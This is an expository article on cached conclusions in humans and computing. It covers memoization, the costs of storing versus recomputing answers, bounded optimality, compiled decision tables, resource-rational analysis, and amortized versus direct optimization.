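# Cached conclusions: how reasoning agents store and reuse the results of earlier thinking

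## What a cache is and what the analogy claims

A cached conclusion is a belief, answer or evaluation that an agent retrieves without repeating the reasoning behind it. The term comes from computing, where a cache stores results that a machine has already computed or fetched, so that it can look them up instead of producing them again. People seem to do something similar. Most adults who hear "seven times eight", or are asked whether their street is safe at night, answer at once with no sense of working anything out. Lenat, Hayes-Roth and Klahr (1979), in *Cognitive Economy*, described caching as a technique for artificial intelligence programs and argued that it also occurs in human memory. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Cached Thoughts*, used the idea to warn about beliefs that people repeat without having examined them.

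The idea of cached conclusions matters mostly for bounded agents, which have limited time, memory and computing power. It is relevant to human habits and heuristics, to what entitles people to beliefs whose reasons they have forgotten, and to how trained neural networks produce their answers. How well the analogy fits each case depends on which features of a computer's cache we expect the case to share, so this section describes computer caches first.

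### Keys, hits and misses

A router passes packets of data along a network. For each packet, it has to search its routing table for the outgoing port that leads towards the packet's destination, and this search is slow. In *Hints versus caches*, a teaching note for a computer systems course, Saltzer (1996) reports Raj Jain's measurement that about half the packets arriving at a router port had the same destination as the packet just before them. Keeping the last answer next to the port could therefore save time.

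In this small cache, the destination address is the key, which describes the question the router has answered, and the outgoing port is the stored value. If the next packet has the same address, the lookup is a hit and the router skips the search. If the address is different, the lookup is a miss, and the router searches the table as it would have without a cache. It can then save the new answer over the old one. Dropping an entry to make room is called eviction.

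Now suppose an engineer changes the routing table. The cached port was right when the router saved it but may now be wrong, which makes the entry stale. The router's software has to invalidate the entry (mark or remove it) or update it whenever the table changes. This upkeep is unavoidable because, on a hit, the router uses the stored port without checking the table. Saltzer calls this "the burden of being authoritative."

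Saltzer contrasts this with a hint. A router that used a hint would keep only a pointer to the place in the table where it last found the answer, and would read the current entry there first. If the pointer is out of date, the address at that place will not match the packet's, and the router will fall back on the full search. A stale hint does little harm because the router can check it quickly.

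Most caches hold more than one entry but cannot hold everything. MIT's *Concurrent Caching* (2004) describes a cache as usually a copy of some "ground truth" kept elsewhere, and says its designer must decide how much to keep and how to keep it up to date. Keeping too little can wipe out the benefit. Lampson (1983), in *Hints for Computer System Design*, warned that a cache too small for the values in active use will thrash. Suppose a store holds 100 entries and drops the oldest when full, and a program repeatedly runs through the same 101 questions in order. The store drops each answer just before the program needs it again, so the program never gets a hit. Lampson advised enlarging a cache when its hit rate falls and shrinking it when many entries lie unused for a long time.

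### Memo functions

The router's cache holds an answer that the router fetched from a table. A program can also cache answers that it computes, saving a function's output the first time it sees an input and returning the saved output when that input recurs. This technique, called memoization, goes back to *"Memo" Functions and Machine Learning* (Michie, 1968). Michie wanted computers to make their own programs more efficient by learning from experience as they ran.

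Michie distinguished a function from the means of finding its values. For the factorial function, a procedure for working out factorials and a printed table of them are two such means. He proposed that the machinery for any function should have a "rule part", which computes values, and a "rote part", which is a lookup table (quoted in Popplestone, 1998, a summary also titled *'Memo' Functions and Machine Learning*). The machine automatically selects which part to use for each evaluation, and every evaluation by rule adds an entry to the rote part. Michie pictured a person who must supply highest common factors on demand and who builds up a card index of past answers. In the programming language POP-2, one line of code gave the factorial function a rote part with room for 100 entries.

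He also allowed the rule part to modify itself to agree better with the contents of the rote. Memoization as programmers now understand it doesn't include this self-modification. Hall and McNamee's *Improving Software Performance with Automatic Memoization* describes a library that converts existing procedures into ones that store the results of their earlier computations, with no change to the source code.

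The Fibonacci numbers show how much work a cache can save. Let fib(0) = fib(1) = 1, and for larger n let fib(n) = fib(n − 1) + fib(n − 2), which gives 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. A program that simply follows this rule calls itself twice for every n above 1. To compute fib(5), it computes fib(3) twice, once directly and once as part of computing fib(4), and this duplication compounds as n grows.

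The number of calls has an exact formula. Write C(n) for the calls needed to compute fib(n), counting the first. Then C(0) = C(1) = 1, and C(n) = 1 + C(n − 1) + C(n − 2). Adding 1 to both sides gives

C(n) + 1 = [C(n − 1) + 1] + [C(n − 2) + 1].

So C(n) + 1 follows the Fibonacci rule, but starts from 2 and 2 where fib starts from 1 and 1. It is therefore always twice fib(n), which gives C(n) = 2·fib(n) − 1. Since fib(30) is 1,346,269, plain recursion makes 2,692,537 calls to compute it, including 10,946 calls to fib(10).

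With memoization, the program computes each of the 31 values from fib(0) to fib(30) only once. Each value from fib(2) upwards requires two further calls. Including the opening call, that makes 59 calls, of which 31 are cache misses and 28 are hits.

### When a cache changes no answers

The memoized program returns 1,346,269, just like the slow one. A cache like this is transparent, meaning that it changes the time and memory a program uses but not its answers. A cache is transparent if the key determines the value. The right answer can be written as f(q, w), where q is what goes into the key and w is everything else the answer depends on, which for fib(30) is nothing. An entry that was right when saved and hasn't been corrupted since will still be right at lookup if f(q, w) is the same for every w that could arise in between.

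In *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs*, Sharafi and Shahbazi (2026) present planning software that caches a logical reasoner's verdicts, and they list among their contributions a proof that the caching does not change the results.

The best-known cache, the hardware that speeds up access to a computer's main memory, fails the condition without extra measures. It stores the contents of each memory location under the location's address, and those contents change whenever a program writes there. Lampson describes several ways to handle such cases. One is to invalidate the entry after every write. Another is to update it with little computation. For example, if the stored value is the sum of 1,000 numbers and one number changes, the system can subtract the old number and add the new one. A third is to put more information in the key. Lampson gives the example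 of a processor that translated instructions as it loaded them into its cache. Each translation was right only for one position of a procedure's working memory. The designers therefore included that position in the key along with the instruction's address, so that a later run with its working memory elsewhere could not use the wrong translation.

Lenat and his co-authors settled for less than transparency, since their program Eurisko could return a stale answer within limits set by the request. Eurisko kept its concepts as records with named slots. When it had worked out the generalizations of the concept "primes" (numbers, objects, anything), it saved the list in the matching slot, along with a mark that this was a cached value, the time and memory the computation had taken, and the date on the program's internal clock. A later request might allow Eurisko to use the stored list if it expected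 recomputing to take more than 200 milliseconds or more than 40 units of memory, or if the entry was less than three cycles old. Otherwise, Eurisko computed the list again.

In everyday life, people store conclusions under keys that leave out facts the conclusions depend on. Suppose a woman eats at a restaurant called Rosa's several times in the spring, weighs the food against the price, and concludes that the place is good. In the autumn a friend asks her about it and she says it's good, but the chef whose cooking she judged left in July. She had stored her verdict under the restaurant's name, which hasn't changed, so the lookup was a hit. If the key had also included the current chef, the lookup would have been a miss and she would have had to think again.

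To use that better key, she would need to find out who is cooking before every lookup, and her verdict also depends on the owner, the suppliers and her own taste, all of which can change. Invalidation is no easier, because she may read in the local paper that the chef has left and never connect the news with her opinion of Rosa's. Her verdict also isn't much like one of Saltzer's hints, because it is hard to check quickly whether "good" still describes the kitchen.

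### A test for caching in a mind

If a mind's cache is often opaque in this way, sameness of answers cannot be the mark of it. The claim has to concern the process by which the answer arrives, and it comes apart into three pieces that one can test separately:

1. The agent stores a result, and not merely the material from which it could draw one.
2. A later cue retrieves that result.
3. The agent does not rerun the original reasoning in order to answer.

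If an agent stores its conclusions, having answered a question once should affect how it answers later. If it retrieves them by a cue, the benefit should shrink or vanish when someone rephrases the question so that it no longer matches the key. Speed is only weak evidence that the agent hasn't rerun its reasoning, because practised reasoning is quick too. A better test is to change one of the grounds (the evidence and reasoning from which the agent drew the conclusion) and see whether the answer changes. The tester also has to know that this agent would have taken the change into account if it had reasoned afresh. Someone who never cared about chefs will still say "good" after the chef changes, even if they think it through again.

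Existing definitions vary in how much of this they require. LessWrong Wiki's *Cached thought* requires nearly all of it, defining a cached thought as an answer that someone reaches by recalling an earlier conclusion instead of reasoning from scratch. Alignment Forum's *Cached Thoughts* is looser and includes any idea, attitude or belief that a person formed in the past and has not re-evaluated since. A fear of dogs left over from childhood would count under that definition, though it may not have come from any reasoning.

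Remembering an experience is different from remembering a conclusion about it. If the woman recalls the overcooked fish, the good bread and the size of the bill, and forms her verdict only when the friend asks, she is reasoning at that moment from remembered evidence. If her standards have changed since the meal, her verdict will reflect the change, which a stored one would not.

A skill also differs from a cache in that it extends to new questions. If someone has only memorized that 17 × 24 is 408, then 17 × 26 is a cache miss, but someone who can multiply two-digit numbers in their head has Michie's rule part and can work out both. Lenat and colleagues made a similar distinction. Caching in the narrow sense replaces a calculation with a lookup, while long experience of deduction may yield a faster algorithm, and long experience of open-ended search a rule of thumb. All of these can count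 as amortized inference, the broader practice of spending computation in advance or reusing it so that many related questions take little computation to answer.

### Three uses of the analogy

Writers put the comparison to three different uses, and Yudkowsky's essay makes all of them within a page or so.

The analogy can be a design argument. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and Yudkowsky cites a "hundred-step rule" that any real-time mental operation must finish within about 100 sequential steps. A programmer who had to work with a vast number of such slow processors would cache as heavily as possible. This is a reason to expect that the brain stores answers, but it doesn't show that it does. The rule limits the number of sequential steps but not how much the brain can do in parallel at each one.

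The analogy can also be a psychological hypothesis. Yudkowsky offers as a "good guess" that most of human cognition consists of cache lookups, but he gives no experiment to support it. Lenat and colleagues did point to data. An earlier theory held that people store each fact once in a hierarchy and derive the rest. If so, they would derive "a dog is an animal" from "a dog is a mammal" and "a mammal is an animal", and would take longer to confirm it than either of those. Rips, Shoben and Smith found that people confirm "a dog is an animal" much faster than "a dog is a mammal". This is evidence against the idea that people derive the link through "mammal" every time, and it fits a direct lookup. It does not show that anyone first inferred the link and then saved it, since children hear dogs called animals long before they hear the word "mammal".

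The remaining use is as a criticism. To call a belief a cached thought is to accuse its holder of not having checked it. Yudkowsky retells the story of a man who wanted to remove his chimney and remembered a neighbour's confident advice to knock out the fireplace, let the bricks drop, knock those out, and repeat. It went badly. The man thought afterwards that he would have seen the flaw if he had questioned the idea, and Yudkowsky suspects that he would have examined it more critically had it been his own. The psychological hypothesis alone can't justify the criticism, because a stored answer may be right, and 56 is no worse an answer for having come from memory. The critic also has to show that this particular answer was doubtful and that checking it was worth the time.

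According to the design argument, time is short. A reader commented under the essay that nobody can recompute everything, so the advice to stop and think applies to a small fraction of cases at best. The reader suggested dividing the work. If 100 people each recompute ten different conclusions, and one in a hundred differs from the stored version, the group has checked 1,000 conclusions and has only ten corrections to share. The scheme works only if the fresh answers are more reliable than the stored ones.

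## Why an agent with limited computation stores results

### The hundred-step argument

In *Cached Thoughts*, Yudkowsky guesses from the slowness of neurons and the hundred-step rule that most of human cognition consists of lookups. The argument works only if looking up a result takes fewer steps than working it out. Yudkowsky adds that lookup suits neurons, which are good at recognizing things and completing patterns.

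The step count comes from connectionism, which models thinking with networks of simple connected units. Feldman and Ballard made the argument in 1982, in the paper that gave connectionism its name, and Feldman, Fanty and colleagues repeated the arithmetic in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (1987). People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to perform its basic operation. If each operation takes five milliseconds, half a second allows 100 operations in a row. The best artificial intelligence programs of the time needed millions of steps for the same tasks.

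That comparison depends on what counts as a step. A philosophy page from the University of Hong Kong gives the example of pressing a "print" button, which is one step for the user, although the computer prints the document letter by letter. If one neural step does more work than one program step, 100 neural steps may accomplish more than a 100-step program could.

The rule also limits only fast responses. Someone who thinks about a job offer for ten minutes has time for 120,000 five-millisecond steps. Many of the beliefs that worry Yudkowsky, such as the idea that death gives life meaning, concern questions people could consider for as long as they liked.

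The weakest part of the argument is the step from the rule to caching. Feldman and colleagues took the same rule as evidence for massive parallelism instead. One of their examples is the Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see in two ways, with one corner or another nearest to them. When the view flips, the apparent depth of every corner and edge flips in less than a second. Feldman and colleagues modelled this with a network of 26 units and 138 links, in which compatible interpretations strengthen each other and rival ones suppress each other. The network settles on a view of the whole cube without looking up a stored result.

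Their example from language is closer to reasoning. In "Bob threw a ball", the reader takes "ball" to mean a sphere. If the sentence continues "for charity", those words favour the meaning "dance", which changes the meaning of "threw". The model needs stored word meanings to do this, but not a stored interpretation of the sentence. It can therefore produce a fast answer by processing stored material in parallel.

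A reader of Jeff Hawkins's book *On Intelligence* raised a similar doubt in a forum post, *100-Step rule*. The reader understood the book to argue that the brain must rely on memory because 100 steps are too few for a big calculation, and pointed out that activity spreads. If every active neuron set off three new ones, activity could spread from one neuron to 100 billion, roughly the number in a human brain, in about 23 steps. So 100 steps clearly leave room for a great deal of computation, although reaching that many neurons isn't the same as making them compute something useful.

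Parallelism may help less with deliberate reasoning. According to *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, roughly a hundred-millionth of the rate at which the senses can take in information. People can do only one thing at a time, even though their peripheral nervous system processes thousands of items in parallel. If working through a problem keeps a person from thinking about anything else, then retrieving the conclusion next time frees them to think about something else. This is a better reason to expect caching than the step count, but it doesn't show what share of thinking consists of lookups.

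### When storing an answer pays

The case for storing results applies to any agent for which computing takes time or other limited resources, not only to those with slow neurons. The following simple model, which doesn't come from the literature, illustrates why.

Suppose an agent will face the same question k times, and working out the answer costs c each time. The agent could work it out once, save it at a cost of s, and retrieve it on each of the k − 1 later occasions at a cost of r each time. Each time the agent retrieves the answer, there is a chance q that it is wrong, and a wrong answer causes a loss L. The ​quantities c, s, r and L are all in the same unit, such as money.

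Computing the answer every time costs kc. Storing it costs c + s + (k − 1)(r + qL). Storing is therefore cheaper when

(k − 1)(c − r − qL) > s.

Each time the agent reuses the answer, it saves the amount in the bracket, c − r − qL. With c = 100, r = 2, s = 10, q = 0.05 and L = 1,000, each reuse saves 100 − 2 − 50 = 48. This is more than the 10 needed to store the answer, so storing it leaves the agent better off from the second use. If L is 3,000 instead, each reuse loses 52, and storing the answer leaves the agent worse off however often the question comes up.

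An agent rarely knows k in advance, but it can replace k − 1 with the expected number of later uses. With L = 1,000, even a one-in-four chance of needing the answer once more justifies saving it, since a quarter of 48 is 12.

### When to check a stored answer

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Someone who half remembers that 8,633 is 89 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication, whereas finding the factors from scratch would take many trial divisions.

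Suppose a check costs v and detects every wrong entry, and the agent then recomputes the answer. Each later use costs r + v + qc with the check and r + qL without it. Checking is better than trusting the entry when

v < q(L − c).

The limit is 45 with L = 1,000 and 145 with L = 3,000. But the agent can also ignore the store and recompute, which takes 100 units. Checking is better than recomputing only when v is below (1 − q)c − r, which is 93 here. So with L = 3,000, a check that takes 120 units is better than using the stored result unchecked but worse than recomputing. The table covers each later use and leaves out the initial step of saving the result.

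| Loss if wrong (L) | Recompute | Trust the entry | Check, v = 20 | Check, v = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 12 | 27 | 127 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 52 | 27 | 127 |
| 3,000 | 100 | 152 | 27 | 127 |

The model keeps q fixed, but stored answers usually become more likely to be wrong as they age. With L = 3,000, trusting the entry is better than recomputing only while q is below 98/3,000, or about 3.3%. If each week brings a 1% chance of a change that makes the answer wrong, q is about 3.0% after three weeks and 3.9% after four, so the agent should stop trusting the entry after three weeks. Eurisko's age limit on its stored lists served this purpose.

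The model also assumes that fresh reasoning is always right. If fresh reasoning is wrong with probability e, storing adds an expected loss of only (q − e)L per use. With L = 3,000 and e = 0.04, this is 30 instead of 150, and storing is worthwhile again from the second use. For this reason, a tired or hurried person may do better to trust an old conclusion.

Other simplifications are harder to repair. In the model, the stakes are the same on every occasion, every lookup finds its entry, and the agent uses no resources to keep a saved entry or to choose between trusting, checking and recomputing. In practice, an agent that estimated q and L before every lookup could easily use more computation than the lookup saved.

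### Bounded optimality

In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, first presented at a workshop in 1987, Horvitz (2013) evaluated a reasoning strategy by both the benefit of better information about the problem and the disadvantages of the reasoning itself, such as delay. A theory of rational choice that ignored these disadvantages would always favour the most accurate method. A system has what Horvitz called bounded optimality if it selects the available strategy with the highest expected value, taking both benefits and disadvantages into account.

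Horvitz's example is an automated system in an intensive-care unit. A patient has fast-changing respiratory symptoms, and the system must estimate the probability of a condition before it decides on a costly treatment. It can run a random-sampling simulation, which becomes very precise given time, or use a simplified model that leaves out less important dependencies, which gives a rough estimate sooner. To account for delay, Horvitz multiplied the value of the estimate by a discount that falls from one towards zero as time passes. The product rises while the gain in precision outweighs the delay and then falls, so the system should stop when the product peaks.

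With moderate urgency, the simulation has the higher peak. If the patient shows critical signs of poor oxygenation, the discount falls faster and the simplified model does better. If blood pressure suddenly collapses, a default rule prepared in advance can beat both, even though its advice is worse than what the system could compute with more time. Horvitz drew these curves to illustrate the reasoning and did not measure them, so the example doesn't show how often a stored answer is the best choice.

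Horvitz suggested storing advice for actions that are very important, that come up often, or that the system may need in an emergency. In the model above, importance counts against storing because it raises L. But in an emergency c also rises, because it includes the harm done by waiting, which is also why people practise fire drills. If delay raises c from 100 to 400, a stored answer with L = 3,000 saves 400 − 2 − 150 = 248 per use instead of losing 52.

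Choosing among strategies also takes computation, and choosing how to choose takes more. Horvitz accepted that designers would have to cap this effort to avoid an infinite regress. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) uses a later definition from artificial intelligence research, which applies to whole programs. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program the machine could run would perform better. The machine doesn't have to prove this or weigh its options case by case. A program that always reuses its cached results could meet the definition if deciding when not to reuse them would reduce performance more than the resulting errors do.

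### Compiling decisions in advance

A designer can also store results before any question arrives. *The Compilation of Decision Models* (Heckerman, Breese and Horvitz, 2013, dating from 1989) compares a system that reasons about each case as it comes with one that looks up an action in a table prepared beforehand. Both must decide whether to act on a hypothesis, such as that a patient is having a heart attack, given many pieces of true-or-false evidence.

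A small example shows what the table can lose. Suppose the odds of a disease are 1 to 9 before testing, and treatment is worthwhile if the disease is more likely than not. There are three independent tests. Each is positive in 80% of people who have the disease and 20% of people who don't, so a positive result multiplies the odds by 4 and a negative result divides them by 4. (Heckerman and his co-authors add the logarithms of such multipliers, which gives the same answer.)

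A table that covers only two of the tests has four rows. Its entry for two positive results is "treat", because the odds are then 16 to 9. If the remaining test is negative, the odds are 4 to 9 and the patient should not be treated. The entry was too coarse from the beginning, rather than stale, because its key left out the result of that test, which the right decision depends on.

Adding the missing test would fix the error but double the table's size. A table covering n pieces of evidence needs 2ⁿ entries, whereas the memory needed to compute a decision grows only in proportion to the amount of evidence. Heckerman and colleagues therefore scored each design by the value of its decisions over the system's lifetime, minus the costs of delay and memory. Their procedure starts with an empty table and repeatedly adds the piece of evidence that raises the score most, stopping when no addition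 raises it. It can stop too early, because two pieces of evidence may raise the score together when neither does alone, so the researchers suggested looking a few additions ahead.

They then calculated the losses for some invented patterns of evidence. When several pieces were strong, a table covering about 16 of them, with 65,536 entries, lost less than 1% of the value of full computation. When most of the evidence was weak, the table had to cover around 50 pieces to keep the loss to 1%, which would take about 141 terabytes at one bit per entry. Prepared answers therefore work badly when a decision depends on many weak cues, though they work well when a few cues nearly settle it. The calculation assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true, that observing them is free, and that each is as informative when absent as when present. The exact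 figures would change in a real domain, but each added piece of evidence would still double the size of the table.

A branching set of rules can take less space than a full table. In one of their examples, the system acts at once if the first piece of evidence is true. Otherwise it checks a second piece, and checks a third only if the second is true. This tree stores four actions, while a table covering every combination of the three pieces would store eight.

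Preparing answers in advance also requires the designer to work out every row, including rows for cases that will never occur. Saving answers as they arise avoids this extra work.

### Choosing what to store

An agent that saves answers has to decide which are worth keeping. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) describes the main trade-offs. Storing a complex inference saves more computation than storing a simple one but takes more memory. Inferences the agent makes often are more worth storing than rare ones. A complex inference isn't worth storing if the agent can assemble it from simpler ones it already has, and simple inferences are worth storing when they can be used as parts of larger ones.

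The multiplication table for single digits has 100 entries, and anyone who has memorized it can work out larger products by long multiplication. Memorizing the table for two-digit numbers would take 8,100 entries, most of which a person would rarely need.

Having the parts in memory lowers c for the larger question. Suppose c falls to 5, r = 2 and s = 10 as before, and the stored answer is never wrong. Each reuse then saves 3, so storing the larger answer gives a net saving only from the fifth use. The value of an entry therefore depends on what else is in the store, and an agent can't find the best set by judging each entry separately. Gershman and Goodman called the balance subtle and suggested studying it with resource-rational analysis.

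### Resource-rational analysis

Resource-rational analysis applies bounded optimality to human psychology. Lieder and Griffiths define the best heuristic for a situation as the one, among those a person's brain can execute, that maximizes

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used.

Time and attention spent on one decision are not available for later ones. A researcher first describes the problem that some mental ability solves, then proposes a set of procedures the mind might use, along with the time and attention each one requires. The researcher works out which procedure makes the best trade-off and compares its predictions with people's behaviour. If the predictions fail, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

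A researcher could study caching this way by including retrieval, retrieval with a check, and fresh reasoning among the possible procedures, and predicting when people should switch between them. People wouldn't have to do this calculation themselves. Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, development and learning have already found good procedures for most decisions. They don't expect the procedures to be perfect, since learning also has limits and people have incomplete information about their surroundings.

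People sometimes think for longer than they should. Lieder and Griffiths discuss experiments in which people try to earn as many points per second as they can by making simple judgments, such as whether more dots are moving left or right. In a 2014 study they cite, Holmes and Cohen found that people gathered more evidence before answering than the amount that would maximize their points per second under a mathematical model. Limited time alone therefore doesn't guarantee that people will avoid unnecessary thinking, and they might also reuse stored conclusions less than they should.

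Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that Lieder and Griffiths present resource rationality as a method for researchers but sometimes claim that people are resource-rational. He argues that the method and the claim should stay completely separate. Lieder and Griffiths call their approach a methodological device and write that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. But they also present it as an explanation of many biases in human decisions, which requires more than a useful method.

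The difference matters for caching because the method allows researchers to revise their assumptions about effort and error. Suppose people keep working out an answer that they should retrieve from memory, according to the model. A researcher could assume that retrieval takes more effort, or that people expect more of their stored answers to be wrong, until the model matches their behavior. That match would not be evidence that people use their memory well. Better evidence would come from measuring the effort and error rates of retrieval and reasoning in separate tasks, using those measurements to predict at which repetition people will start to rely on memory, and only then observing what people do.

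## Stored answers compared with learned shortcuts

An agent can also use old work to answer a new question. Suppose a program has worked out that the square root of 4 is 2 and the square root of 9 is 3, and someone then asks it for the square root of a different number. People apply "caching" to at least three ways of using those two results.

The program could keep an exact table, which would give it a hit on 9 and a miss on 36.

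A program that has stored the square roots of 4 and 9 could combine them to find the root of 36. Since 36 is 4 × 9, one multiplication, 2 × 3, gives the exact answer, 6. The memoized Fibonacci program combines stored results at every step. With fib(29) and fib(30) saved, it needs only one addition to get fib(31). But combining works only when the new question breaks down into old ones. Multiplying 4s and 9s never gives 6, so the square-root program can't get the root of 6 this way.

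Or it could fit a function to the two results and throw them away. The straight line through them is

g(x) = 1.2 + 0.2x.

For the square root of 6, the line gives 2.4, close to the true value of about 2.449. For the square root of 100, it gives 21.2, but the true value is 10. An exact table would have no entry for either number, so the program would compute the right answers.

The program had never worked out the square root of 6, so its answer of 2.4 is not a cached conclusion. The answer still came from earlier work, and it took almost no new computation.

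### How tables and fitted functions fail

A missing entry in a table is easy to detect. A stale entry is harder to detect, but this table of square roots can't have one because square roots never change.

A fitted function returns a number for every input, so it never has a cache miss. The line gives 2.4 for the square root of 6 and 21.2 for the square root of 100, and nothing in the outputs marks the second as less reliable. Between 4 and 9 the line is never more than 0.05 too low, because the curve of square roots is nearly straight there. Beyond 9 the curve flattens while the line keeps rising at the same rate, so the error grows without limit.

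Mistakes also spread differently. Suppose the program had wrongly computed the root of 9 as 3.5. The table would be wrong only about 9, and deleting that entry would fix it. A program that combined results would also get 7 for the root of 36, and if it had saved that answer, someone would have to trace and delete it too. The fitted line would give 2.6 for the root of 6 instead of 2.4, and almost every other answer would change. The line has no entry to delete, so the only fix is to fit it again.

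Some methods fall between stored answers and learned shortcuts. *Saving RNN Computations with a Neuron-Level Fuzzy Memoization Scheme* (2022) contrasts ordinary memoization with a fuzzy kind, which allows a small loss of accuracy. If a fuzzy table of square roots matched any number within 0.5 of a stored one, it would return 2, the stored root of 4, for 4.1, whose root is about 2.025. It would still have no answer for 6 or 100.

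### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge, a researcher at an AI safety company, set out a more general version of this contrast in Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. Direct optimization searches for the best answer to each case as it arises. Let x be the case, y a possible answer, and f(y; x) a score that is lower for better answers. Then

direct(x) = the y that minimizes f(y; x).

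For square roots, f could be (y² − x)², with y restricted to positive numbers. A chess program that explores possible continuations before each move is also a direct optimizer.

Amortized optimization fits a function to many solved cases and then applies it. Let the solved cases be (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, and let g(x; φ) be a function whose shape depends on adjustable numbers φ, such as the height and slope of a line. Then

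φ̂ = the φ that minimizes the sum over i of (g(xᵢ; φ) − yᵢ)²,

amortized(x) = g(x; φ̂).

The minimization in the upper line happens once, during training. Answering a new question takes only the lower line.

Readers found mistakes in Millidge's formulas for estimating an unknown θ from data x. For the direct case, he chooses θ to minimize the distance between an approximate distribution q(θ; x) and p(x, θ). One reader pointed out that θ is the quantity q assigns probabilities to, so the minimization should run over the settings that determine the shape of q. The same reader objected that the target should be p(θ | x), the distribution of the unknown given the data, instead of p(x, θ), the joint distribution of the data and the unknown. This objection matters less because the two differ by the factor p(x), which is constant once the data are fixed, so the best q is the same. For the amortized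 case, Millidge minimizes over the numbers φ but labels the result θ. An earlier version also maximized a loss, which would select the worst function instead of the best.

A function can also be trained without solved cases. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes a method that adjusts the parameters φ of a function g to minimize the average of f(g(x; φ); x), where f measures how poorly an output solves the problem x. For square roots, the trainer would square the function's output and compare it with x, without needing to know that the root of 4 is 2. A function trained this way amortizes computation even though nobody computed and saved answers for it to learn from.

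The choice of method matters when a question has several right answers. Suppose the training cases list both 2 and −2 as square roots of 4. The function that minimizes squared error will return their average, 0, which isn't a square root of 4. Scoring the output directly avoids this because only 2 and −2 get a perfect score.

### What the shortcut saves

Amos compared the two approaches on a network trained to encode images of handwritten digits. The network took 0.4 milliseconds to solve a batch of 1,024 encoding problems, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. If training took ten hours (an invented figure), the network would save time overall only after about 4,500 batches.

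In another comparison, a learned policy chose actions for a simulated humanoid robot about 1,000 times faster than an optimizer that started from scratch in each state. Amos used a neural network to score the actions. He warned that such networks have blind spots, which an optimizer could exploit by finding actions that score well but work badly on the real system.

Amos found that amortization works best when similar cases have similar solutions and the range of cases isn't too wide. He noted that learning the function often takes more computation than solving the original problems, and that learned functions are usually less accurate than standard solvers.

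When answers are easy to check, a system can detect a bad one and send the question to a slower solver, as Amos suggested. The line gives 21.2 as the square root of 100, but 21.2 squared is about 449. A program that made this check would reject the answer and compute the root properly. The check lets a system detect when a fitted function has failed, much as it can detect when a table has no entry for a question. This doesn't work for a question like whether to take a job, because nobody can quickly score the answer.

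### Starting from a stored guess

A system can also start from the shortcut's answer and improve it. An ancient method for finding the square root of x takes a guess y and replaces it with the average of y and x/y. One step from the line's guess of 2.4 for the root of 6 gives 2.45, which is within 0.001 of the root. Three steps from its poor guess of 21.2 for the root of 100 give 12.96, 10.34 and 10.01. Amos calls a model semi-amortized if it uses f while producing its answer, and fully amortized if it doesn't.

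How much memory is a computing step worth? Pan, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *Memory–Computation Tradeoffs in Semi Amortized Parametric Optimization*, studied a system that stores solved problems, retrieves the solution to the one nearest the new problem, and improves it with K steps of gradient descent, a method that repeatedly moves the answer in the direction that lowers f fastest. They asked how many solutions it must store to guarantee an error of at most ε on every problem in the range. For a well-behaved class of problems, the number is at most proportional to

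(ρᴷ/ε)ᵈ,

where d is the number of quantities that distinguish one problem from another, and ρ is a number below 1 that is smaller when the steps converge faster. With ρ = 1/2 and d = 3, each extra step cuts this bound to an eighth. With d = 10, it cuts it to less than a thousandth. A few steps of fresh computation can therefore replace a very large store, especially when problems vary in many ways. They also proved a lower bound, which has the same form except that √ε replaces ε, so the effect of extra steps is the same in both.

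For another class of problems, in which f is flatter near its minimum, Pan and colleagues found a threshold in K beyond which more memory brings no benefit. The results assume that f has a single valley, so that moving downhill always leads towards the best answer. In a problem with many valleys, a good stored guess might matter much more, because it could determine which valley the search ends in.

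### "Cached" or "amortized"

The writer Gwern Branwen has objected to the word "cached" for what minds and neural networks do, because it suggests a database of things an agent knows, whereas most results of past computation show up in what an agent does. He prefers "amortized". One of his examples is a network that learns to bet on a biased coin. The network can learn to count heads and tails instead of storing an answer for every sequence. There are 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 flips but only 21 possible numbers of heads, and the count contains everything in the sequence that bears on the coin's bias. Such a network can therefore give exactly the right answer for a sequence that never occurred in training.

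John Wentworth, who studies theoretical models of agents, defended the word in a reply to the same reader Gwern was addressing. The reader had pictured a cache as a copy of something kept elsewhere in memory. Wentworth explained that the stored items are the outputs of functions that take a lot of computation. For example, working out the value of a bus pass from all of a person's goals would take a lot of thought. If the person has already stored how much they value getting to work on time, they can work out the pass's value from that and store the result too. In Wentworth's picture, most stored values are derived from other stored values.

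The bus pass and the coin counter illustrate different mechanisms. The value of the bus pass is a specific result stored under a specific key, and it can go stale if the person moves to within walking distance of the office. The coin counter stores no entry for any sequence, so no entry can go stale, although the counting rule would stop working if the coin's bias began to drift. "Amortized" describes both examples, but "cached" fits only Wentworth's. Using it for the coin counter would suggest that the network can answer only for inputs it has already processed.

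### Is the line sharp?

In the Conjecture post, Millidge supports the distinction by imagining unlimited computing power. A direct optimizer would then find the best possible answer, while an amortized one would only become a perfect predictor of the kind of answers it was trained on. For example, a network trained to copy the moves of average chess players would, at its best, predict how average players move. One reader objected that extra computing power can also produce more training data. If a learning agent used that power to try everything, the data would include the best solutions, and the fitted function could learn them.

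Another reader pointed out that a language model set to always pick its top-rated next word is also maximizing something. So is a program that looks up the average past reward of each move and plays the move with the highest. So choosing the highest score can't be what makes an optimizer direct. A better criterion, from Amos's definitions, is whether the system evaluates the objective f for the current case. A chess program that looks ahead evaluates the consequences of its move in the current game, which the program with the table of past rewards doesn't do.

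Even this criterion is a matter of degree, since a system can take any number of steps to improve its first guess. It can also learn these steps. *Iterative Amortized Inference* classifies methods by whether they amortize the starting point, the rule for improving it, or the whole mapping from question to answer.

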